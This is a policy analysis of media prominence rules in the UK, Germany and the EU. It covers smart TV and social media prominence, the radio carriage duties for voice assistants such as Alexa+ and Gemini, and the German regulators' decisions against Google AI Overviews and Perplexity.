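A smart TV rule can make BBC iPlayer easier to find, but many viewers open YouTube instead, and the rule has no effect on what they see there. Across all devices, people in the UK spend an average of 51 minutes a day on video-sharing platforms and 25 minutes on broadcasters' on-demand services. One in five children aged 4 to 15 goes to a video-sharing platform first when they switch on the television.

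In its 2025 review of public service media, Ofcom recommended that YouTube and similar platforms work with the broadcasters to make public service content prominent, on fair commercial terms, and said the government should consider legislation to support this. Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy seemed ready to act on this in September 2025, when she pledged to legislate, according to InPublishing's *SoE welcomes pledge by government* (2025).

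By June 2026 the government had retreated somewhat. In the Green Paper, DCMS expresses a "strong preference" for voluntary agreements and says it isn't yet deciding whether to legislate. It cites a deal announced in January 2026, under which the BBC makes programmes for YouTube. The deal shows that the two sides can cooperate, but making programmes for a platform doesn't guarantee them prominence there. Platforms may negotiate partly because of the threat of a law, so voluntary agreements probably work best while the government keeps open the option to legislate.

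In the Green Paper, DCMS also describes three models for deciding what should get the benefit. Public service status could belong to institutions, as it does now; to services, such as a documentary channel on YouTube; or to individual items that meet an agreed definition, whoever made them. Murray told journalists that YouTube itself might count as public service media for some of its content (Tobitt, 2026, *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube*).

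For AI assistants, this choice matters more than the number of tiles. An assistant uses pieces of articles and programmes, so the third model suits it best. That model is also the most intrusive, because someone has to assess a very large number of individual items. Under the institutional model, officials assess six broadcasters and don't have to assess the content.

### Trustworthy news in social media feeds

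The Green Paper treats news separately and goes further. DCMS says it will "explore legislative options" to make social media companies, and perhaps video-sharing platforms, give prominence to trustworthy news. Reuters' *UK considers forcing social media firms to prioritise trusted news* (2026) names Facebook, YouTube and TikTok as examples. However, Murray told journalists that the government would first ask the companies to act voluntarily and could legislate if they refused.

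The main example behind the proposal is the rioting that followed the Southport killings in the summer of 2024. Ofcom concluded that recommendation algorithms played a pivotal role in spreading misleading and divisive claims. Research for DCMS found that local media helped calm the unrest by giving space to community and religious leaders and the police. This is decent evidence that good local reporting is valuable during a crisis, but it doesn't show that people inclined to believe a rumour would have changed their minds if a newspaper article had appeared above it.

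DCMS also notes that people who use public service news are better informed, more trusting of institutions and less polarised. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who trust institutions may be more likely to choose the BBC. A prominence rule would mostly affect people who don't currently choose public service news, and they may react to it differently.

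Six principles are to guide the design. The measures should leave users feeling in control, adapt to new technology including AI, and specify outcomes while letting platforms decide how to reach them. They should also serve every part of the country with relevant news, protect a plurality of views, and use open and transparent criteria to determine who counts as trustworthy. DCMS asks the public whether prominence should be permanent or apply only in periods of heightened vulnerability, and whether users should be able to switch it off. It also promises research to test several ways to achieve prominence on social media.

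The third of these principles, on outcomes, breaks with the television rules, which prescribe layout through channel numbers and tiles. A personal feed has no fixed layout, so the regulator would have to measure a result across many users instead. One possible measure is exposure share, the proportion of all displayed sources, weighted by position, that belongs to beneficiaries. It would also suit AI assistants because it doesn't depend on any particular screen. But a target for exposure share would amount to a quota, and the government would have to justify the figure it chose.

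A crisis-only rule limits how much the state interferes with what people normally see, but someone has to declare the crisis, and a government under pressure has an interest in that decision. A permanent rule avoids this problem but also affects ordinary political argument. If the government chooses a crisis trigger, it would be wise to let a body that ministers don't control declare the crisis.

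### Who would count as trustworthy

DCMS has not settled on a definition, but it may start from that of a "recognised news publisher" in the Online Safety Act 2023. Licensed broadcasters that publish news qualify. Other organisations qualify if they are based in the UK, their main purpose is publishing news written by different people under editorial control, and they have a standards code and a complaints procedure.

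Nothing in this list concerns accuracy, and the Online Safety Act even accepts a standards code that the publisher wrote itself. CMS's *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media* (2026) points out that the definition also includes publishers of celebrity gossip. Such a broad definition made sense in 2023, because Parliament wrote it to protect journalism from the Act's content-removal duties. Including a bad newspaper does little harm when the only benefit is protection. But the top of a feed has few places, and if hundreds of publishers are entitled to them, the platform still chooses which ones people see.

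DCMS could narrow the group by attaching further duties, such as better complaints procedures, stricter rules on AI-generated content or work on media literacy. Each duty would make the label more meaningful but also give officials more influence over newspapers that currently answer to no state regulator. An official definition of trustworthiness poses a serious danger that needs separate treatment, but a definition loose enough to be harmless may also be too loose to improve anybody's feed.

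### Objections, and where the proposal stands

The loudest objection came from Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee (2026), who wrote to Nandy about the plan on 14 July 2026. The Telegraph summed up his letter in the headline *Congress warns British social media changes are an attack on free speech* (2026). American constitutional law doesn't apply to a British statute, but the companies concerned are mostly American, and pressure from Congress can make a law politically harder to pass. The objection is partly right. A prominence rule doesn't remove anyone's posts, but it pushes some lawful speech further down because the state prefers other speakers.

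British newspapers have mixed interests. Theo Bamber of the News Media Association, which represents national and regional publishers, told Tobitt that a definition without enough independent publishers would narrow "the range of trusted voices available to people". He is arguing for a wider list of beneficiaries, which would include the association's members. Some newspapers fear the conditions of joining. Jordan's letter cites a Telegraph report that ministers might force newspapers to join a state regulator. The starting definition doesn't require that, and The Telegraph would almost certainly meet it already, so the fear is about what ministers might add later. That concern is fair, even though Petley (2026), writing in Byline Times, sees less creditable motives behind the right-wing newspapers' hostility.

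The proposal also leaves out AI assistants, although DCMS is worried about them. The Green Paper warns that AI summaries satisfy readers without sending them to the publisher, and it cites BBC research in which 51% of AI answers about the news had significant problems. That research dates from early 2025, so current assistants may do considerably better. The government currently addresses AI summaries through competition law, which gives publishers some control over how Google uses their work. The prominence duty would cover only social media and perhaps video platforms.

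The timing was also poor. DCMS published the Green Paper on 23 June, a day after Keir Starmer announced his resignation as Prime Minister, and the consultation ran until the end of August. In late September, *'Platforms Will Push Back'* (Taylor, 2026) still described compulsion as something the government might choose. CMS expects any resulting changes to take many years. The smart TV rules support that estimate, since platforms still have no compliance deadline more than seven years after Ofcom recommended the rules.

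## United Kingdom: radio on voice assistants

The rules for smart TV platforms have no start date yet, but those for voice assistants apply from April 2027. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri will then have to play a licensed UK radio station when a listener asks for it. Part 6 of the *Media Act 2024* imposes this carriage duty, and ministers have decided that it also covers the generative AI versions of these products.

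In Britain, 87% of people listen to the radio every week, and voice-activated devices account for 18% of all listening, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the designation of Radio Selection Services* (2026). An ordinary radio picks up whatever stations broadcast in the area, but a smart speaker relies on one company's software to recognise the station's name, find its stream and start it. Radiocentre (2025), the trade body for commercial radio, supported the law because technology companies might exploit this position to become anti-competitive gatekeepers. Its members stand to gain from the law, and it described a risk more than actual harm. But the risk is plausible, since all three companies also sell music streaming services that compete with radio.

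### What happens when someone says "play Radio X"

Radio X is a commercial station owned by the British radio group Global. Suppose it is on Ofcom's list of protected stations and a listener asks an Alexa speaker to play it. Amazon then has four duties.

- Play the station. Amazon must take "all reasonable steps" to make the command work. If Alexa doesn't understand, it should ask the listener to repeat or clarify the request, according to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act.
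- Add nothing without permission. Before the station starts, Alexa may briefly name it and the service that delivers it. Alexa may play an advertisement first only if Global agrees, and it may not interrupt the programme.
- Use the station's preferred stream. Global can ask Amazon to deliver Radio X through its own service, Global Player. The BBC can choose BBC Sounds, and a small station can choose an aggregator such as TuneIn.
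- Charge the station nothing for any of this.

The listener's preferences override the rules on interruptions and streams. An alarm the listener has set may interrupt the programme, and a listener who prefers TuneIn to Global Player can keep using TuneIn. Amazon is also not at fault if Global requires an add-on that the listener hasn't installed.

Generative assistants are built for conversation, so the ban on additions could matter more for them than for older assistants. An assistant that answered "play Radio X" by suggesting the user try Amazon Music first would break the rule, even if nobody had paid for the suggestion.

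A station has to apply to Ofcom to get on the list. Its online stream must carry the same programmes at the same time as a BBC or licensed broadcast, although the advertisements can differ. Community stations qualify on the same terms as national ones, but internet-only stations and podcasts don't qualify. As with American cable must-carry, nobody assesses the quality of a station's journalism, so officials have little room for favouritism.

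The duty also avoids the main drawback of prominence rules. A listener who asks for Radio X wants one station, so playing it doesn't push another station down a list. Because the law makes the assistant do what its user requested, it is hard to object to on grounds of free choice.

### How Ofcom chose the three assistants

The Culture Secretary can designate a service only if its use for listening to internet radio in the UK is "significant". The Act sets no numerical threshold. It requires Ofcom to consider how many people use a service and how they use it, and it allows ministers to consider particular settings such as cars, where drivers may depend heavily on one assistant.

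Ofcom settled on a threshold of 700,000 UK users, roughly 1% of the population, based on current levels of use and on how people listen to radio through voice devices. It used the same number for smart TV platforms, but counted devices there instead of users. Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri each passed the threshold, and together they account for about 95% of the people who use voice assistants to listen to internet radio. A lower threshold could therefore have added only services that share the remaining 5% or so, and each extra designation would have brought another company under the rules for a small gain in coverage.

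The threshold counts only people who listen to radio through the assistant. A chatbot with 20 million British users would fall below the threshold if hardly any of them used it to play radio. To set a threshold for a duty covering news answers, a regulator would have to count something else, such as people who ask an assistant about current events. That is harder to measure than radio listening, because a question about a tax reform might be a request for news, homework help or financial advice.

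### From the Act to April 2027

Most of Part 6 took effect in August 2024, but the government held back the central duties, according to the official annotations to the *Communications Act 2003*. Ofcom's *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025) opened a consultation on the draft recommendations in October 2025, and Ofcom sent its final report to the Culture Secretary on 19 March 2026. The government then held a consultation from 15 July to 9 September.

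Ofcom drafted the code of practice, which recommends ways for the companies to comply, before the result was known. It opened a consultation on the draft on 14 September, with responses due by 9 November, according to RadioToday's *Voice assistants move closer to radio regulation* (2026). On 12 November, media minister Ian Murray confirmed the designations in a statement to Parliament. RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026) gives April 2027 as the start of the new protections.

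The final code is due in spring 2027, so the companies may have only weeks between seeing it and having to comply. The short notice is probably manageable, because they already know their duties from the Act and most of their assistants' radio functions exist today. The process will still have taken almost three years for a fairly modest rule. Amazon announced Alexa+, its generative AI assistant, during that time.

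### Why Alexa+ counts as Alexa

If Alexa+ were legally a new service, ministers would need another Ofcom report, another consultation and new regulations before they could designate it. Amazon could meanwhile move its customers to Alexa+ and leave the duties attached to a product that nobody used. The government avoided this by treating Alexa+ as an upgrade of the same service.

It gave several reasons in July. Customers keep the same terms of use and privacy policy. The two versions are very similar to use, and most users won't pay a separate fee because Alexa+ comes with a Prime subscription. Amazon will reportedly upgrade these users automatically. The add-ons, routines and device connections that let Alexa play radio remain. Amazon has said that 97% of the 600 million Alexa devices it has sold can support Alexa+, and users can move easily between the two versions.

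These reasons aren't equally strong. Amazon sets its own terms of use and prices, and a company could change both to escape designation. The continuity of the radio functions is much stronger evidence, because the law regulates those functions and a company couldn't easily remove them without annoying its customers. The shared devices matter too, since someone who has owned the same kitchen speaker for years will reasonably expect it to keep playing the same stations.

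None of the reasons depends on the underlying AI model. This seems right, and any wider regulation of AI assistants would need to do the same, because companies replace their models so often that a designation tied to one would be out of date before a regulator had finished consulting on it.

### The harder case of Gemini

The government was more tentative about Google and Apple. In July it wrote that the same approach was "likely to apply" if Google upgraded Assistant to Gemini or Apple gave Siri a generative AI upgrade. The consultation draft of the UK government's *The Radio Selection Services (Designation) Regulations 2026* (2026) names both "Alexa" and "Alexa Plus", but only "Google Assistant" for Google. Under the draft, a change of name doesn't affect a designation.

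That clause is enough for Siri, which keeps its name anyway. It is less clearly enough for Gemini, because Google could argue that Gemini is a different product that replaces Assistant, which a clause about names doesn't address. The government's position seems to have firmed by November. RadioToday reported after Murray's statement that the designation includes both Alexa+ and Gemini, and Radiocentre's chief executive, Matt Payton, welcomed the inclusion of AI assistants.

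Most of the July reasons probably hold for Gemini on smart speakers where it replaces Assistant. Gemini is also a chatbot that people type into in a browser, and that use has much less continuity with Assistant. The Act covers a service that plays radio "among other things", so a general-purpose assistant isn't exempt just because it has other functions. But the duty applies only to spoken commands, so it doesn't cover typed requests to Gemini.

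This uncertainty matters little in practice for radio. It would matter much more if ministers later attached duties about news answers to the same designation, because Google would then have a strong reason to contest which versions of Gemini the designation covers.

An assistant with no designated predecessor has to qualify on its own. ChatGPT, for example, would need to play stations in response to spoken commands and attract enough radio listeners. Giving the user a link to a station's stream wouldn't count, according to Ofcom's *Statement of principles and methods*. Ministers can ask Ofcom for a new report at any time, and Ofcom must keep monitoring the market.

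### "Play some news" and "what happened today?"

The Act requires the company to make sure that users can select a listed station and have that station play. RadioToday's *Ofcom sets out initial rules to protect radio on smart speakers* (2025) describes the duty as one about stations "requested by name". A listener who says "play some news" hasn't selected a station, so the Act, on its most natural reading, lets Alexa respond with a BBC bulletin, a commercial station, a podcast or a summary it generates, and lets Amazon choose among them for any reason, including a payment from the provider.

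If the assistant replies by asking whether the listener would like LBC or BBC Radio 5 Live, the rules on advertising, streams and charges apply only once the listener names a station. But nothing in the Act controls which stations the assistant offers.

Some requests are neither specific nor fully open. Someone who says "play the BBC" has named a broadcaster with many stations, and the sensible response is to ask which one. "Play my local station" might identify one station in a rural area and a dozen in London. The code could usefully cover these cases, because a company that treats every imprecise request as open would gain a good deal of freedom.

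A question like "What happened today?" falls further outside the law's scope, because the listener hasn't named a station and the assistant answers in its own words without playing one. Even if the whole answer came from the BBC's website, Part 6 wouldn't require the assistant to name the BBC, link to it or represent its reporting accurately.

So the law guarantees access to a source for people who already know which source they want. It barely regulates defaults, except that when a listener asks for Radio X without mentioning Global Player or TuneIn, the station chooses how the stream is delivered. The listener can override that choice. A similar rule might let a newspaper decide whether an assistant opens its website or its app when a user asks for it. The rule couldn't determine which newspaper the assistant should use for an open question, because every newspaper would choose itself.

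### What the companies can object to

The Act already deals with several complaints that a platform might make. Speech recognition makes mistakes, so the law requires reasonable steps, not perfect results. Building a separate connection for every station could be expensive, but under the *Explanatory Notes*, a company need not use a preferred stream where that would be unduly burdensome. Following Ofcom's code is enough to comply, as it is with the code for smart TVs. The government estimates the net cost to businesses at less than £10 million a year.

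The cost estimate leaves open how often an assistant may fail. A generative assistant might play the right station nine times and the wrong one the tenth time in response to the same words. Small community stations are probably most at risk, since their names may resemble those of better-known stations. If the code accepted a high average success rate across all listening, an assistant could comply while regularly failing to play the stations that need the rule most. Setting a minimum success rate for each station would be fairer to small broadcasters but require many more tests.

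Compliance tests would be easy to score. An inspector would say the name of a station and note whether it plays, how long the introduction lasts and which stream the assistant uses. Ofcom can also order a company to produce information it doesn't already have, which could include the results of thousands of these tests. That power would be just as valuable for regulating AI answers.

Stations can complain through a procedure that each company must set up. Ofcom can then issue a provisional notice, hear the company's response, order it to fix the problem and fine it under the same penalty schedule as smart TV platforms. Platforms cannot charge stations for carriage, but Ofcom may charge fees to both to cover the cost of the regime.

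### How ministers could extend the duty

Ministers can change much of this without a new Act. They could extend the definition of a radio selection service to include typed commands. They can also add duties about stations "of a particular sort", which the Act defines by a station's content or the identity of its provider. Such a duty might require the companies to ensure that the request "play some news" can play a licensed station with regular bulletins.

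That would bring an open request within the law for the first time. Someone would then have to define a news station and, if several qualified, decide which one plays, a difficulty that Part 6 has so far avoided. Ministers would first need a review by Ofcom, a consultation and a vote in both Houses of Parliament. These powers concern access to radio stations, so a duty covering an assistant's own answer to "what happened today?" would almost certainly need a separate law.

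## Germany: public value lists and AI search

German regulators have concluded that their existing media law covers answers that an AI assistant composes itself, which Britain's radio rules don't. In July 2026 they ruled under the State Media Treaty against Google and Perplexity, an American company whose chatbot uses web searches to answer questions. The treaty took effect in November 2020 and is an agreement among Germany's 16 federal states, which are responsible for media law.

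The treaty's findability rule, the German version of a prominence rule, requires selected channels and apps to be easy to reach on television screens. The treaty also requires media intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, to disclose how they rank journalism and to apply their criteria evenly. The 2026 decisions rely on the duties for intermediaries, but the states' plans for AI draw on both these duties and the findability rule.

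### Who gets on the public value list

The findability rule applies to the menus people use to choose channels and apps on smart TVs, set-top boxes and similar devices. Viewers must be able to reach broadcast television as a whole from the first level of the menu. Among broadcast channels, the treaty favours those of the public broadcasters, commercial channels that have to carry regional programmes, and other private channels that contribute especially to the diversity of opinion and programming. A similar provision covers the public broadcasters' apps and comparable private ones.

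The other private services have to apply for this status. The state media authorities decide on the applications. These are 14 regulators that supervise private broadcasting and online media, and they act together through a Commission for Licensing and Supervision, known as the ZAK. A place on the resulting "public value" list lasts three years. The treaty tells the regulators to consider:

- the time a service gives to news about politics and current affairs
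- the time it gives to regional and local information
- the ratio of its own productions to bought-in ones
- the share of its output that is accessible to people with disabilities
- the ratio of trained staff to trainees in programme production
- the share of European works
- the share of output for young audiences.

Regulators can count nearly all of these criteria without judging whether the news is accurate or fair. This limits political favouritism, but it also lets a channel with many hours of slanted political coverage do well on news. The treaty assigns no weights to the criteria, so regulators still have considerable discretion over, for example, a channel that is strong on local reporting and weak on subtitles.

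Germany's approach falls between the American cable rule, which ignores what stations broadcast, and the British preference for named broadcasters. German regulators measure merit, or at least things that tend to go with it. An American court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the criterion on political news.

The treaty doesn't rank the favoured services against one another. It lists alphabetical order, genre and audience reach as acceptable ways to sort a menu, and it lets users change the order. A manufacturer that sorts by reach will put the biggest broadcasters ahead of a small channel that may need the prominence more.

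Even so, companies think a place on the list is worth a legal dispute. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-7* (2026) reports a German ruling that a teleshopping channel has no right to greater visibility through inclusion on the list. The ruling is unsurprising, but the attempt makes some sense because in-house production is one of the criteria, and a shopping channel presumably makes most of its own programmes. If regulators relied only on quantitative criteria, they would sometimes have to reward services that few people would call valuable.

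No published study seems to have measured whether the list has changed what people watch. Services gain or lose the status at fixed intervals, so a researcher could compare channels that narrowly qualified with channels that narrowly missed, provided the regulators released their assessments.

The list would be hard to reuse for AI assistants. Its criteria apply to a whole service, so a channel that qualifies because of its news gets the same advantage for its quiz shows. This does little harm on a television menu, since the viewer picks the channel and sees what is on. But an assistant that had to favour listed services would need a way to identify which parts of their output qualified them, and minutes of airtime are little help in judging a single article on a tax reform.

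### What search engines and social networks must do

The duties for intermediaries do not require a list. *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force* (Etteldorf, 2025) describes the detailed rules that the state media authorities added on 1 January 2025. A media intermediary is an online service that collects, selects and presents other people's journalistic content to the public without combining it into one overall offering. The definition also covers an intermediary function built into another product, so a search tool inside another company's app can qualify.

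The duties apply to companies with an average of more than one million users a month. Such a company must appoint a representative in Germany, disclose its criteria, and not discriminate against journalistic content whose visibility it strongly influences.

The disclosure must be in German, and users must be able to reach it in no more than two clicks, without logging in. It must cover the conditions for being included in the service, including automatic filters and any effect of payments. For ranking, the company should explain what it optimises for, how personalisation works and what the individual steps are. For an AI assistant, the duty would cover how it rewrites queries and ranks retrieved pages. It would be much harder to apply to the wording of the answer, because a company can describe its instructions to a model but often can't explain why the model built a paragraph around one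 article and ignored another.

For the ban on discrimination to apply, regulators must establish that the intermediary has a "high level of influence" on the visibility of journalistic content. They look above all at its role in shaping opinion, and may also consider its market position, its reach and how long people use it. This requirement helps with a problem that the British radio rules leave open. A popular chatbot would easily pass the German user threshold, but regulators would still have to show that it matters for news.

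The treaty forbids companies from departing from their usual criteria without justification and from using criteria that systematically and unfairly hinder some providers. Etteldorf lists legal obligations, technical aspects of presentation to the user, and protection of the service's integrity as objective reasons that can justify different treatment. Normally the affected publisher has to complain, although the authorities can act on their own in obvious cases. If they find an infringement, they can issue a formal objection, prohibit the practice or block content, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explained when the first proceedings began.

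### The government health portal

The authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein opened those proceedings in December 2020 over a cooperation between Google and the federal health ministry. Google was giving priority in its search results to gesund.bund.de, the government's health portal. The regulators announced their objection in the ZAK's *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021), a press release on the first discrimination cases.

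Under a non-discrimination duty, the preference for the government health site was itself the problem, because other health publishers had no chance to earn the same position. The duty stopped a ministry and a dominant company from arranging between themselves what the public would see first. Under a prominence rule, the same site would seem an ideal beneficiary, because it is official and sells nothing, and in December 2020 the country was in the middle of a pandemic.

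A strict reading of the duty could make search results worse if the government portal was the best source. But Google could still rank the portal first whenever its ordinary criteria put it there. And because a legal obligation counts as an objective reason, a legislature could still order a preference openly, after debate and subject to court review. An AI company that hard-coded a preference for government health advice into its assistant in Germany would face much the same objection as Google did.

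On the same day, the ZAK dismissed four complaints from regional publishers about Google News Showcase, which displays panels of content from publishers that have signed agreements with Google. So the regulators didn't treat every commercial arrangement as discrimination. They have continued to monitor the product, though, and the *Jahresbericht 2024*, the annual report of the Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein authority (MA HSH), includes a section on whether it limits media diversity.

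Disclosure has also been contentious. Facebook's owner, Meta, disputed whether German or European law governs what it must disclose, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Facebook must meet the German requirements until that question is settled. EU law limits what a member state can demand of platforms based elsewhere in the Union, and uncertainty about those limits affects German efforts to regulate AI.

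### The decisions on Google and Perplexity

In early 2026 the regulators turned to AI search. heise online's *AI Overviews* reported the start of proceedings against Perplexity and Google. The authority for Berlin and Brandenburg handled the Perplexity case, and the one for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein handled the Google case. The ZAK announced the results on 14 July.

The ZAK classified the services as both content providers and media intermediaries, according to its statement, which AFP's *Medienaufsicht* (2026) quotes at length. The two classifications apply to different parts of the same page. The text of the AI answer is the provider's own content. The sources and further links attached to it largely determine which other content people can find, so these functions "meet the criteria of a media intermediary". Press reports differ on what the regulators decided. The Decoder's *Germany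 puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* leads with the services' classification as content providers, meaning companies that publish material of their own. Hartung, in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* (2026), writes that the decisions classify makers of AI-generated content as intermediaries for the first time.

This split seems sensible because the companies both write a text and choose which publishers to point to. It also prevents a company from escaping one set of duties by accepting the other. Thorsten Schmiege, who chairs the ZAK, told Hartung that the classification depends on how a particular product uses AI and that regulators have to examine each case. A chatbot that answered from training alone and displayed no links would presumably be only a content provider.

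The regulators found that Google had failed to meet the transparency rules and had discriminated against journalistic content. They reasoned that AI Overviews are Google's own content and appear prominently above the search results, which makes the ordinary links harder to find. For Perplexity, The Decoder lists only missing disclosures and the lack of a representative in Germany. Hartung writes that both companies broke the ban on discrimination, but the reasoning AFP quotes for this concerns Google's results page, so The Decoder's narrower account is probably right.

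According to Hartung, who follows Schmiege, the orders require the two companies to stop hindering providers of journalistic content, publish the required information and name a representative. The decisions took effect immediately, and each company had one month to appeal. There is no public report of whether either appealed. Google has disputed part of the factual background, calling studies that show few clicks on source links flawed. The Decoder notes that Google has released no data of its own to refute them.

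Two of the three orders are easy to follow. Perplexity can quickly appoint a representative, and both companies can write a page about their ranking criteria. The order to stop hindering publishers is much vaguer. Google could move the summary below the links, shrink it, show it less often, or display more links beside it. It isn't obvious which of these would satisfy the regulators or bring publishers more readers.

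None of the reported findings concerns the content of the answers. Nothing in these decisions would prohibit an AI Overview from describing a tax reform entirely from the government's point of view, as long as Google properly disclosed its criteria and kept the links visible. The intermediary rules govern access to other people's journalism, and the framing of an answer is part of what the ZAK classified as Google's own.

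### Whether putting the summary first is discrimination

The regulators applied the rule to Google in an unusual way. In the health portal case, Google favoured one outside website over others, whereas here they object that it favours its own text over everyone else's. The argument depends on both classifications. Google would have no content of its own to favour if the summary were just a way to display search results, and it would be free to put its own article at the top of its page, as newspapers do, if it were only a publisher.

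Google has at least one serious defence, because the rules accept technical aspects of presentation to the user as an objective reason for different treatment. Google can argue that a summary belongs above the links it summarises, as an abstract belongs above a paper, and many users presumably want an answer first. The regulators' best reply is that convenience can't justify everything, because a dominant search engine could otherwise replace its results with its own articles on the same grounds.

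The state media authorities commissioned a legal opinion, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), which supports them on classification. According to Schäfer, in *Rechtsgutachten* (2026), Oster and Busch also insist on proportionality. AI systems have no fundamental rights, but the companies behind them do, so any measure has to weigh their freedom to do business against personality rights, fair chances for other speakers and the risk of distorting public opinion. The finding that the authorities have jurisdiction deserves some caution because they paid for the opinion. Still, Oster and Busch recommend a new legal category for AI search engines, which suggests that they see the existing rules as an imperfect fit.

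The ZAK's argument would lead to odd outcomes if applied more widely. Perplexity's answers work in much the same way as Google's, and The Decoder points out that the same concern should in theory apply to them. But Perplexity has no traditional results page for its summaries to push down. If regulators applied the argument only where a list of links already exists, a company could avoid it by removing the list, which would leave publishers worse off. To prevent this, regulators would have to specify how visible outside journalism must be within an answer, which goes beyond even treatment and comes close to a prominence rule.

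### Munich and Berlin

A regional court in Munich had already ruled against Google after two publishers sued over AI Overviews that linked them to dubious business practices, including subscription traps. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own content and denied Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to services that pass on other people's material. The judges reasoned that the system analyses and combines several websites to produce new statements that may appear in none of them. The notice that AI had created the text didn't change their conclusion. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that the company was contesting the decision.

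The Munich ruling supports the regulators' view that the answers are Google's own, but not their finding of discrimination. The case was about who is responsible for a false statement about an identifiable business, so the judges didn't have to decide whether Google may place a correct summary above a newspaper's link.

German case law isn't uniform either, because a Berlin court has reached a conflicting result on AI Overviews. If higher courts treated an overview as a presentation of third-party search results, Google would regain much of its protection from liability, and the claim that it favours its own content would lose its basis. If they follow the Munich court, the ZAK's decisions will be on firmer ground, although the regulators will still have to show that the placement is unfair.

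Liability also influences defaults, even without an official list of good sources. A company that is liable for its summaries has reason to rely on careful publishers, to check claims about named people and firms, and to show no summary when the evidence is weak. This pressure works only where somebody has a right to sue. A one-sided summary of a tax reform defames nobody, so Google could show it widely without facing a case like the one in Munich. Companies may also protect themselves by avoiding controversial subjects, which would leave users without information on them.

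### The states' plans for AI answers

The states are reforming the treaty in two parts, the first of which mainly adapts it to EU legislation. According to Meese's *Federal states propose new digital media treaty* (2025), the first part keeps the findability rule and the ban on discrimination by intermediaries, and adds references to the related EU provisions. It would also make the state media authorities responsible for parts of the EU's AI Act, including some of its transparency duties. Schleswig-Holstein's government was informing the state parliament about the first part in early July 2026 (Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, 2026).

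The second part covers the new duties for AI. In October 2025 the states' Broadcasting Commission, which prepares media law for the state governments, adopted key points for this part. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*, stresses that they set out aims and options, not legal wording. For AI services relevant to media and public opinion, the options include mandatory source citations and links, and plausibility checks of answers against reliable sources. The commission also wants to make journalistic content easier to find online, strengthen the public value criteria, and add positive obligations and anti-discrimination rules for certain companies.

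The states still supported the idea a year later. In September 2026, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that they wanted a new media treaty to regulate the providers of AI-based information systems. The plan would also relax advertising restrictions so that media companies can earn more.

A duty to link to sources is the easiest of the measures under discussion to enforce, because an inspector can count how many answers cite something and check whether the links support the claims beside them. It would help readers verify answers and would at least give publishers credit. But a link to a press release would satisfy the duty as well as a link to an investigation.

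Plausibility checks would affect the content of the answer more directly. A company might have a second model compare each draft with a set of reliable sources and correct or withhold claims that the sources contradict. This could work well for factual claims, such as the date a tax cut takes effect. It would be much less useful for framing, because two reliable newspapers can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the tax cut is fair. If one local paper uncovers a scandal, a cautious system might also suppress the true story until established sources confirm it.

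Someone would also have to decide which sources count as reliable. The states could leave this to the companies, which would reduce the duty to little more than having a procedure. They could instead use an official list, which German regulators already have experience compiling. But a public value list based on minutes of news and European works does not measure accuracy. If the states checked AI answers against it, a decision about which channels to display first in a television menu would affect what an assistant presents as true.

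A findability duty for assistants would require AI companies to favour some sources, whereas in the health portal case the regulators enforced equal treatment against a privileged source. The treaty already combines the two principles for television by treating similar services alike except where the law itself favours some, and the states could do the same for AI. Television viewers can still scroll to an unlisted channel, but an answer with four links may omit an unlisted outlet entirely. Small and new publishers would have the most to lose, unless the criteria made it easy for them to qualify.

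In the key points, the states also want to reward media companies that invest in journalistic standards, for example by letting them benefit from findability rules or from a ban on platforms restricting their content. This could raise standards without forcing anyone to comply. It would also give regulators influence over newspapers and websites that depend on AI answers for readers. Publishers would find it harder to decline the incentive as more people use assistants for news.

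Oster and Busch want a package similar to the states' for their proposed category of AI search engines. According to Schäfer's summary, it would regulate responsibility for AI content, source citations and links, the disclosure of selection and ranking mechanisms, and discrimination against journalistic services. It would also secure the findability of especially trustworthy sources. PPC Land's *German media coalition demands AI rules as big tech turns into gatekeeper* reports that a coalition of media companies fears becoming mere "data and input suppliers" for AI systems. Its demands also include payment for the companies' work and control over how AI companies use it. Neither findability nor a plausibility check would provide this payment or control. An assistant could cite a regional newspaper in every answer about its city, and the newspaper might still not earn enough to employ reporters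 there.

Any new treaty needs the agreement of all 16 state governments and then all 16 state parliaments. This makes it hard for one governing party to rewrite the rules for its own benefit, but it also makes the rules slow to change. Until the states agree, regulators must rely on the existing duties of disclosure and equal treatment, and Google can contest in court whether those duties cover the order of items on a results page.

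## European Union: general interest media

European Union law allows member states to adopt prominence rules, but it limits which companies those rules can bind. The German duties for intermediaries may fail because of that limit. *Reform of AVMSD* (Ledger, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), reports that Spotify has challenged the duty to disclose ranking criteria, and that in July 2025 a Berlin court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the duty can apply to a company from another member state. France, Italy and Flanders face the same question about their rules for smart TVs. A country regulating the defaults of AI assistants would face it too, since OpenAI and Google serve European users through Irish companies.

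### The option in Article 7a

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive is the EU's main law on television, streaming services and video-sharing platforms, and member states must write its requirements into national law. Article 7a, added in 2018, allows but does not require member states to take measures to ensure the "appropriate prominence" of audiovisual services of general interest.

The article doesn't define "general interest" or "prominence", and it doesn't mention the platforms that would have to provide that prominence. An accompanying recital refers to content of general interest, whereas the article refers to services, so a country might give prominence to a broadcaster's whole app or only to its news.

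Most member states that wrote the article into national law copied it word for word, according to *Challenges and requirements for implementing due prominence* (2025), a Vrije Universiteit Brussel study. Such a law gives manufacturers little guidance, because it doesn't specify which apps to make prominent or where to put them on the screen.

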